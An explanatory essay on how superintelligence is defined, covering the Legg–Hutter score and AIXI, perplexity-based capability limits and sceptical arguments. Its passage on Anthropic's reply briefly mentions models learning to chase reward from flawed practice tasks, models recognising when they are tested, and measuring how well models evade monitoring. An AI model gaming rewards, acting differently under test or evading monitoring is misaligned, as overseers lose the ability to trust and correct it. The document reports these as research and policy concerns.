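They call this "human obsolescence" and reject it for two reasons. The first is that it sets the bar higher, perhaps much higher, since people who use AI to extend their own abilities might keep contributing long after AI alone has overtaken every unaided group. Chess supports this argument, since teams of a person and a program remained competitive with programs alone for nearly two decades after Deep Blue's win.

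The other reason is that the name could mislead people into thinking they would be obsolete. Even if they had no thinking left to contribute, it would still take people to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. A duller name would avoid this problem.

The rejected definition is easier to test than the adopted one. A laboratory can give the same tasks to a system alone and to the system with a team, then compare the results. The system fails if the team does better, but it may still fall short of the definition if the team does no better, because a larger or better-organised team might have helped.

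### Petitions, laws and official language

The best-known public appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), uses a definition close to Bostrom's. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The definition appears only in an accompanying paragraph of context, which describes leading AI companies as aiming to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person individually, as in Good's definition, or everyone together, which is a far higher bar than even Genewein and colleagues set.

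News reports loosened the wording. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported that more than 800 people had signed the statement when it came out on 22 October 2025, and described the statement's target as AI systems "more intelligent than humans". That description leaves out how far the systems would surpass humans and in how many domains.

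Inspectors could in principle test whether a finished system met the statement's definition, given a list of tasks. That would be too late for a ban on development, because a system has to exist before anyone can test it. They would need to measure something earlier, such as the computing power a company uses for training.

Lawyers and legislators have often used a less demanding definition. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses the term for AI agents that "generally outperform humans" in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, with no required margin. This suits the paper's subject, because the problems that arise when AI agents sign contracts, go to court and draft rules don't depend on the agents being far better than every expert. A test of paid work could partly show whether AI agents meet this definition, but "generally", like "virtually", doesn't specify the exceptions.

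The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets an even lower bar for ability. Its "artificial superintelligence" only has to match or exceed people across most domains. It must also work autonomously for long stretches and potentially be able to alter itself in ways that could escape human control. Testers could check autonomy, and they could check ability given an agreed list of domains. But the condition about escaping control depends on a forecast, so competent testers could disagree about the same system.

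State laws can avoid the question by regulating harm. Kolt points out that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both refer to the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A court can apply that standard without deciding how clever the model is.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence" but left the legal definition of AI unchanged. This is the broadest official use of the term, and it doesn't depend on ability. Any system that counts as AI qualifies, presumably including a spam filter. If Congress enacted the prohibition that the 2025 statement calls for and used the agencies' term, the law would also ban spam filters.

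## Intelligence as a single score with an upper limit

A domain-by-domain test depends on how someone lists the domains, so the verdict can change if medicine is counted as thirty domains instead of one. Superintelligence can also be defined by treating intelligence as a single quantity and requiring a very large amount of it. A poor result in one field then only lowers the total, and nobody has to decide how many weak fields to allow. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave an exact version of this view in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Both also helped write Google DeepMind's 2026 report (Genewein et al.), which uses their score as the theoretical basis for its account of superintelligence.

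### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that interacts with an environment one step at a time. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Chess against a fixed opponent is an environment in this sense, and so is a maze or a day's trading on a stock market, provided that a computer program could simulate it and work out the rewards. The agent's score is

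Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

π is the agent, or more exactly the rule that determines its next action after any history. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that the agent collects in environment μ. Legg and Hutter limit the rewards so that the total always lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. That length depends on the programming language, so the formula also needs a fixed *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Υ (capital upsilon) is the final score.

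The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment μ, so an environment that takes ten more bits counts 1/1,024 as much. The weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance across many environments, as they do, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force even for people who accept the principle, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't follow that doing well in a simple world should count for more than doing well in a complicated one.

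Tic-tac-toe is not a problem for this score. A child who plays perfectly earns the best reward the game allows, the same as any other perfect player, so the two tie on that term of the sum. The tie doesn't matter because the score depends only on the total, whereas Good's contradiction came from requiring a large lead on every term.

Nobody can calculate the total exactly, however. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the score as only asymptotically computable, which means a calculation can get ever closer to it but never finish. They built a prototype test that approximates the score and tried it on several learning programs.

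### AIXI, the agent at the top

Hutter described the agent with the highest score, AIXI, in 2000, before the score existed. Legg and Hutter later derived their measure from the ordering of agents already in Hutter's theory.

AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it discards the hypotheses that the observation contradicts and reweights the others by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. It then calculates the average future reward of every possible plan over the remaining hypotheses, takes the first action of the best plan, and repeats the process after the next observation. Someone also has to specify how much a distant reward counts against an immediate one because, as Genewein and colleagues note, this trade-off has no unique solution.

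AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. It tries an unfamiliar lever when the information is likely to bring more reward later than AIXI gives up by trying it, and stops once it is sure enough what the levers do.

No agent has a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI. A plan's score is the sum of each environment's weight times the plan's reward in that environment. Before AIXI has observed anything, this sum equals the plan's average reward over AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI picks the plan that maximizes it.

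Genewein and colleagues call this limit "Universal AI" and treat it as the end point of the scale, above any superintelligence that people could build. They do this because we can study superintelligence from two directions. We can extrapolate from today's systems, which may mislead if later systems are very different, or we can start from a ceiling that mathematicians already understand and ask what approaches it. AIXI is uncomputable, but some programs approximate it from below and provably improve with more computing time. The simplest ones need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for each steady gain, so they have little practical use.

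A continuous scale also makes exact thresholds unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues require only a significant difference in score between a human-level system and a superintelligent one, which they informally describe as outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything.

AIXI is a method of learning and begins with no experience, so a language model trained on much of the internet would at first beat it at French. A fair comparison would be between AIXI and the model's whole training procedure, or between the model and an AIXI that has received the same data. Even then, a specialised method may do better on a particular set of tests, and AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only when the set is broad enough.

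AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world or reason correctly about another agent of its own kind. All its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them contains an AIXI. According to Genewein and colleagues, a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues addresses both problems.

### The highest total and the best result everywhere

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every individual environment. Suppose there are two worlds, each with two doors, and the agent may open only one door. In the first world, the left door gives a total reward of 1 and the right door gives 0. In the second world, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell beforehand which world it is in. If the first world has weight 1/4 and the second has weight 1/8, AIXI opens the left door, because that adds 1/4 to its score and the right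 door would add only 1/8. In the second world, AIXI therefore gets a reward of 0, while an agent that always opens the right door gets 1.

No agent could do well in both worlds, so this is hardly a defect in AIXI. But AIXI would fail a strict test of every environment, because a person who habitually turns right would beat it in one of these two.

The two kinds of test can also disagree when luck is not involved. One example has three environments with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

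| Environment | Weight | System A's reward | Humans' reward | Added to A's total | Added to humans' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.0625 |
| Total | | | | 0.6875 | 0.4375 |

System A's total is more than one and a half times the humans', but A collects only a fifth of what they do in the third environment, so it fails Yudkowsky's definition, which allows no such shortfall. Under the score, no result in the third environment could put the humans ahead. If A got 0 there and the humans got a perfect 1, A would still lead by 0.675 to 0.5, because its advantage in the first environment is worth 0.2 and the third is worth at most 0.125.

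This matters because nearly all the situations people care about are complicated. If a simulation of a hospital takes a thousand bits more than a simulation of a maze, which is a very modest guess, the hospital's weight is smaller by a factor of 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. There are vastly more long programs than short ones, so complicated environments together still count for something, but almost any single one counts for practically nothing. A defender could reply that only a very good general learner could get a high score, and that such a learner would probably manage a hospital too. That is plausible, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

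Genewein and colleagues don't apply the score literally, and their informal definition would exclude system A unless the third environment were a rare exception. They also consider limiting the sum to tasks that interest humans now or in the future. A strict limit would invalidate many theorems about AIXI. A softer version keeps every environment but changes the weights, for example by choosing a different reference machine.

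### How much depends on the reference machine

If a different reference machine had a short built-in command for the third environment, that environment might get weight 1/2, and the other two 1/4 and 1/8. System A's total would then drop to 0.225 + 0.1125 + 0.05 = 0.3875, below the humans' 0.4375, even though neither A nor the humans had changed.

The usual defence is that any reference machine can simulate any other using an interpreter, a fixed-length program that translates between them, so complexities measured on two machines differ by at most the interpreter's length. For a system that only predicts, this limits the number of extra errors a bad choice of machine can cause, because the data keep arriving whatever the system guesses. The defence is much weaker for a score, because a 100-bit interpreter allows the weight of an environment to change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

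The choice of reference machine is a worse problem for an agent that acts than for one that only predicts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, shows that an unlucky choice can make AIXI behave absurdly. For any computable rule of behaviour, such as "never leave the room", some reference machine gives a very short program to the hypothesis that the world is normal while the agent obeys the rule, but that all rewards are zero for ever after the first disobedience. AIXI gives this hypothesis so much weight that it stays in the room, and so it never collects the evidence that would refute it. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls this the *dogmatic prior* and shows that it works only while the rewards for obedience do not fall too close to zero.

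An AIXI built on one machine can thus come close to the lowest possible score on another, and any computable rule of behaviour scores almost as high as AIXI on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They also show that every agent meets a weaker standard, *Pareto optimality*. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every agent qualifies because some environment always rewards exactly what that agent does, and the two doors are the smallest example of this.

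The thesis gives a simpler way to spoil AIXI, which works if AIXI counts reward over only a fixed number of steps. The designer builds a machine that scrambles the meaning of the agent's actions, with equal weight on every scrambling. For each world where button 1 gives a reward and button 2 doesn't, there is then an equally weighted world where the buttons are swapped. Every plan therefore has the same average reward, and AIXI's choice depends on how it breaks ties. This fails if AIXI looks further ahead than the machine's designer allowed for.

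Hutter invented AIXI, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate its faults. He and Leike still say it may serve as a gold standard for AI, though only relative to a chosen machine. They call the choice of machine a big open question. It is fair to object that these machines are contrived and no sensible person would pick one, but "sensible" isn't a mathematical condition. Genewein and colleagues repeat the argument about the interpreter and concede that the choice may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it.

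Training a system on a vast record of the real world would probably prevent absurd behaviour, because the system would be unlikely to start out convinced that leaving a room is fatal. It would also change what the scale measures. If the weights come from the data, a high score means good performance in the sort of world described by the data that somebody chose.

### Perplexity as a practical yardstick

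AI companies already train predictors on large collections of text. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this training can be seen as a limited approximation of the universal predictor inside AIXI, though a designer would still have to add planning. Nobody can compute a Legg–Hutter score, but anyone with a language model can measure how well it predicts unseen text.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, which the company describes as its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

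OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the technical case earlier that month in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives probability p to the correct token, its loss for that token is −ln p, which is the logarithmic score from forecasting with the sign reversed. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens. Perplexity is e raised to this average, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain on average as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

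| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | Expected next, with capabilities nobody can name yet |

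The middle two columns are calculated from the first, and the differences in them look small. A model that talks fluently and a model that settles open problems in mathematics differ by about ten percentage points in the probability they typically give to the correct next piece of a computer program. The test uses programs because OpenAI took the text from its own codebase.

Pachocki argues that new abilities mainly come from better prediction, and that later training draws them out. The benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, whereas prediction is likely to stay informative. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI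 Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he named neither the first limit nor a date.

The limit may matter soon if OpenAI's figures are right. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the research organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the company's published results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,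 doubts this but doesn't rule it out, partly because OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

Like the Legg–Hutter scale, the loss scale has an end, but nobody knows where it is. Loss cannot reach zero, because that would require predicting every token with certainty, and some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki lists this unknown minimum among the measure's weaknesses. As models approach it, smaller improvements in prediction will correspond to larger increases in ability, so limits spaced evenly along the scale would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

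Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 900. One splits the page into 1,000 tokens and averages 0.90 per token, while the other splits it into 900 and averages 1.00. The first looks like GPT-4 and the second like GPT-3.5, although they are equally good. Scoring per character would fix this, but companies also train on different mixtures of data and test on different text. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that the laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind researchers have also complained that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A good predictor of human writing will predict its mistakes as well.

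Perplexity also doesn't compare models with people, so it is a poor basis for a limit on how smart AI becomes "relative to people". GPT-3.5 would probably beat a good programmer at guessing the next token of OpenAI's code, but that wouldn't make it the better programmer. We therefore couldn't infer from a limit of 0.70 how far above humans a model would be. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

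### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Most importantly, loss measures only *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. *Reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well, can make it far more capable without changing the loss. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures Kaplan uses to support this in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The capability index in the last column is Anthropic's internal version of a scale by the research group Epoch AI.

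| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's models show the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

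Pachocki had already conceded the fact behind this objection, writing that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases capabilities without reducing perplexity. The two companies differ over how much this matters. If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities learned in pretraining, a limit on loss will eventually limit all of a model's abilities. But those abilities can improve a great deal before they reach that limit. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On that reading, a limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress made in those years.

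Kaplan next objects that the loss figure is easy to fake. Companies normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to make it look worse. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on another Chinese news site, Kaplan thinks that developers could adjust their training to worsen the loss without weakening the model. They could then evade the limit with almost no drawback.

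Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A flawed practice task can teach a model to chase the reward instead of doing what its designers wanted. Anthropic has thousands of practice tasks and evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents. On its automated tests, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. That fits the idea that more pretraining doesn't cause misbehaviour, but it is weak evidence because, as Kaplan warns, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

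He would keep loss as one measurement among several, including how well a finished model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and proposes a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He would track finished models with capability indices like the one in the table, which reflect the effects of reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But such an index also combines many results into one number, so a model like system A could get a high score while doing very badly at something important.

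## The view that no general ranking above humans exists

A single score can hide a terrible result in one environment behind good results in the others. Sceptics go further and deny that there is any correct way to combine the results. They accept that chess programs beat everyone at chess, since that claim concerns only one domain, but they reject the idea of being ahead of humans in general, and with it the concept of superintelligence. They give five arguments, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

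### Abilities that don't lie on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence does not fall along a single line, though people often picture one with narrow programs somewhere below humans, AGI at about our level and superintelligence above. They imagine someone trying to construct such a line. She sorts all mental work into types of task, gives each type a weight, measures a system on each one and combines the results with a formula, perhaps one that penalizes gross incompetence at anything important. Her Model X gives the system an intelligence of 3.56. A Model Y with other weights is about as plausible and gives a very different number, and no fact about the system determines which model she should use.

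Vision shows how much a scale of intelligence depends on which abilities it includes. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to reproduce it. A scale that includes vision has to measure it together with verbal puzzles, which have little obvious connection to it, while one that excludes vision leaves out a large part of what human brains do.

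Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single underlying ability ties all these skills together, even in people. If one does, a test like IQ could stand in for the rest among humans, but the correlation needn't hold for a machine. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but it doesn't follow that they can do whatever a person with that score can do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that we judge intelligence by tasks and environments that suit humans. Almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea or at the centre of a star, and people can't detect electrical fields in the water. We would seem unintelligent if we were judged by a dolphin's tasks.

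They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's division of very capable AI into two kinds. A superintelligence outperforms people in virtually all domains, while a "savant" system is far above people in some and far below them in others. Schneider puts chatbots such as ChatGPT in the savant group. To behave exactly like a normal adult, a chatbot would have to lose some abilities as well as gain others. A machine could therefore become extremely capable without passing through a humanlike stage, and people waiting for that stage as a warning may miss what is happening.

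Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They call AI "strange intelligence" and predict that AI savants are much more likely than a system that beats us at nearly everything, since machines built differently from us will probably always be worse at something. This prediction could be wrong even if they are right that intelligence doesn't fall on a single line. A different design explains why a machine's strengths and weaknesses don't match ours, as they plainly don't in current models. But it doesn't explain why the weaknesses should stay below the human level as the machine improves, and chess programs already beat grandmasters despite being built very differently from them.

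### Human ability as a set of specialisations

Another objection is that humans are the wrong thing to measure against. Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues make this case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans are bad at chess, and that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is merely much less bad than other people. The best programs would take nearly all the points against him, and it isn't particularly hard to write one that beats him. Walking across a crowded room is harder to program than chess, yet we find it easy because our ancestors' survival depended on it. On this view, people have a set of specialised skills and feel general only because they can't see what they are missing.

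Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so in practice a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The fraction is certainly tiny, since there are 2^1024 ways to assign a yes or no to every ten-bit string, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But almost all of these are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so the size of the fraction is a poor measure of how useful human generality is.

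Goldfeder and colleagues also think that specialists will always win. They argue that a system with finite energy does better by concentrating on a few tasks, so the same AI should not fold both our proteins and our laundry. This may be true, but a superintelligence has to beat humans, not specialised machines. A general system with a chess rating of 3300 would lose badly to a specialist program rated 3700 and still take about 93 per cent of the points against the best human. It also doesn't matter if the general system is really a collection of specialists behind one interface. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky wrote that it makes little difference whether we regard a computing system as a hundred agents or as one, if it behaves coherently from outside.

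Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a replacement for AGI. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns new tasks. This is sensible, since no one can test every skill separately and a fast learner can acquire the skills it lacks.

Comparing systems by how fast they learn still requires someone to decide how much each task counts. Suppose one system learns a board game in an hour and a language in 100 hours, and another takes ten hours for either. If they must learn one of each, the second is faster, with 20 hours against 101. If they must learn a hundred games and one language, the first is faster, with 200 hours against 1,010. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to judge which tasks are useful. Their wording also repeats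 Good's mistake, because no amount of learning lets a machine outplay a careful child at tic-tac-toe.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Sceptics often support the case for specialisation with a mathematical result. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

For example, suppose three closed boxes each hold either a prize or nothing, so there are eight ways to fill them. A method opens one box at a time, may use what it has found to choose the next, and succeeds if it finds a prize within two openings. Every method succeeds in exactly six of the eight cases. Opening the first box rules out half of the cases, but in the remaining cases each of the other boxes is full exactly as often as it is empty, so the method has learned nothing about what they contain.

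The general theorem has the same form. A problem is a function f that gives each of a finite set of candidate solutions one of a finite set of values. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, and any number of steps m,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all possible functions f, and d is the list of values that the method has found after m steps. Any measure of success based on d therefore has the same average for both methods. Someone who wants the highest point in a landscape does no better, on average over all landscapes, by walking uphill than by walking downhill. (The theorem counts only how many different points a method examines and ignores how long it takes to think.)

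This rules out one kind of superintelligence, a machine that is better than humans at every conceivable problem. A machine that does better than humans on some problems must do worse on others. But the average gives equal weight to every possible landscape, and in nearly all of them the height of one point has no relation to the height of the next. Wolpert and Macready say that the problems people face in practice certainly don't come from such a flat distribution.

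A later result makes the condition exact. According to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004), all methods tie on a set of equally weighted problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's values among the candidate solutions gives a problem that is also in the set. Suppose the three boxes always contain two prizes, and the prizes are always next to each other. Only two arrangements are possible, and shuffling can turn them into a third, with the middle box empty, which never occurs. The methods no longer tie, because opening the middle box first always finds a prize at once, while opening the left one first does so only half the time.

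Sceptics still have a good reply, which also comes from Wolpert and Macready. Structure in the world helps a method only if the method reflects that particular structure, and a method designed for the wrong structure can do worse than chance. A general intelligence would have to discover the structure for itself.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet, who had used the theorem to deny that general intelligence exists, with a method that does this. The method is Laplace's rule of succession, which can predict flips of a coin that may be biased. It starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6.

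Laplace's rule gives a run of 1,000 heads a probability of 1/1,001. Always guessing 50–50 gives the same run a probability of 1/2^1000, which is about 10^298 times smaller. If the coin is fair and lands heads exactly 500 times, the rule does worse than the 50–50 guess, but only by a factor of about 25. The no-free-lunch result still holds, because both methods have the same total probability to spread over all possible sequences. Laplace's rule takes a little probability from each of the vast number of disorderly sequences and gives a lot to the few with a strong bias.

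Yudkowsky uses this to rank methods by generality. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person can also notice that a coin is repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule can't do. The ordering is informal and depends on the sort of world we live in, but that is enough for his purposes, since a superintelligence would have to operate in the same world. People can work on the Moon, where none of our ancestors lived, because past experience is still a guide to the future there.

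The no-free-lunch theorem is compatible with Yudkowsky's definition even if "all cognitive domains" includes searching landscapes of pure noise. Every method that doesn't waste steps has the same average performance there, so all such methods are optimal, and the definition allows a superintelligence to be merely optimal in some domains. The theorem also allows one agent to have a higher Legg–Hutter score than another, because that score gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

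### A list of domains to suit the verdict

Most claims about general ability rest on a list of tasks, often written by the person making the claim. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It takes a typical claim from 2023 to 2025, that AI systems of the time were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against five kinds of definition using evidence published in 2024 and 2025.

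| What the definition counts | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Better than people at "most" cognitive tasks | True, if the chosen tasks are accepted as broad enough |
| Economic substitution | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers across the economy |
| Position on a grid of levels | The Morris scheme | "Emerging", the lowest grade of AGI |
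| Match with the human mental profile | Psychological tests, with a well-educated adult as the standard | Not met, because of serious weaknesses such as storing long-term memories |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles | Not met: the best entry in a 2025 contest solved 24 per cent of the private set |

A sixth group of writers declines to take a position, because they think the choice of definition reflects what people value and no measurement can settle it.

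AI has improved a great deal since then, so some of these verdicts may now be different, but Aguilera Briones's main point doesn't depend on them. The claim sounds demanding because it mentions a well-educated adult. The psychological tests use the same standard but require a match across ten broad abilities, whereas the claim requires only a lead on "many" tasks, which its supporters can pick after seeing what the systems do well. Aguilera Briones accepts that it is legitimate to argue that the stricter tests set the bar in the wrong place. But that argument is about which definition should have authority, and the people who make it may have money at stake.

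He did all the sorting and scoring himself and says that others need to repeat the work. The finding that different definitions give different answers is also unsurprising. The more useful finding is that a definition is easy to exploit when nobody has fixed the tasks in advance.

The same applies to superintelligence, although some definitions are easier to exploit than others. Splitting medicine into thirty branches can make a system fail a "virtually all" test, and padding the list can make one pass. If a system is far ahead of people in 17 of 20 domains and its makers add 40 easy ones in which it is also far ahead, its success rate rises from 85 to 95 per cent. Padding doesn't help under a definition that requires success in every domain, because the three failures are still on the list. The makers would have to remove those domains, which is harder to do without anyone noticing. But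 an opponent can always add some tiny domain in which the system fails. Publishing a fixed list before the test prevents both kinds of manipulation. The objection is a strong argument against letting an interested party choose the tasks, but it doesn't show that no fair list is possible.

### No definition of intelligence

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence criticised Bostrom's 2014 book for never defining intelligence. He compared intelligence to precision in engineering, where tools have long been able to make other tools more precisely than any human hand. This "superprecision" is not mysterious, because precision can be measured by the tolerance of the finished parts. Bostrom's book has no such measure for intelligence, so in Lawrence's view Bostrom can appeal to different abilities at different points and combine them into a worst case.

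Lawrence defined intelligence as using information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. A driver who reads a map and takes the shorter road is intelligent in this sense, and the fuel saved measures how intelligent the decision was. Lawrence added the reference to a given task after readers complained that the first version was sloppy. With that addition, the definition can be used to compare two drivers on the same journey, but not a driver with a poet.

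Lawrence also doubts that any machine could surpass us in every respect, because gaining one ability may mean losing another. By rough estimates, a human brain does about 10^13 operations for every bit it can communicate, while a computer with a fast connection does about ten. People therefore have to guess most of what others are thinking, and our emotional intelligence may have grown out of this limit. A machine that shares everything instantly might never develop it. The idea is interesting but speculative. A machine could presumably learn to understand slow communicators without being one, since it has plenty of their conversations to study.

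Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no precise definition of intelligence. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book, they point out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever explains this difference, and compare lacking a definition to not understanding combustion, which doesn't stop a person caught in a forest fire from burning.

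The fire example is a good answer to the claim that an undefined thing can't be dangerous, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular machine is a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's 2016 definition handles Lawrence's criticism better because its test compares performance in each domain and doesn't mention intelligence. The criticism still applies in domains where nobody knows how to score performance, such as giving good advice to a friend.

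### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, think the debate is about the wrong quantity. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" and split intelligence into capability and power, where power is the ability to change one's surroundings. The blogger dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume more capable systems will inevitably be more powerful, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor don't share.

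Narayanan and Kapoor take this view because they think much of what limits a system's power lies outside it. A company has to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to change to accommodate it. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. A system that improved its own design wouldn't remove these obstacles. In a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they therefore reject the idea that self-improvement leads to superintelligence, which they consider either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

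They also argue, contrary to the usual picture of human ability, that people are special because of the tools they have mastered, including AI, and that biology matters much less. Better AI will therefore often make humans better too, which raises the human baseline. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their experts to 2010 technology. Comparing AI with people who use today's tools would instead test whether people still have something to add.

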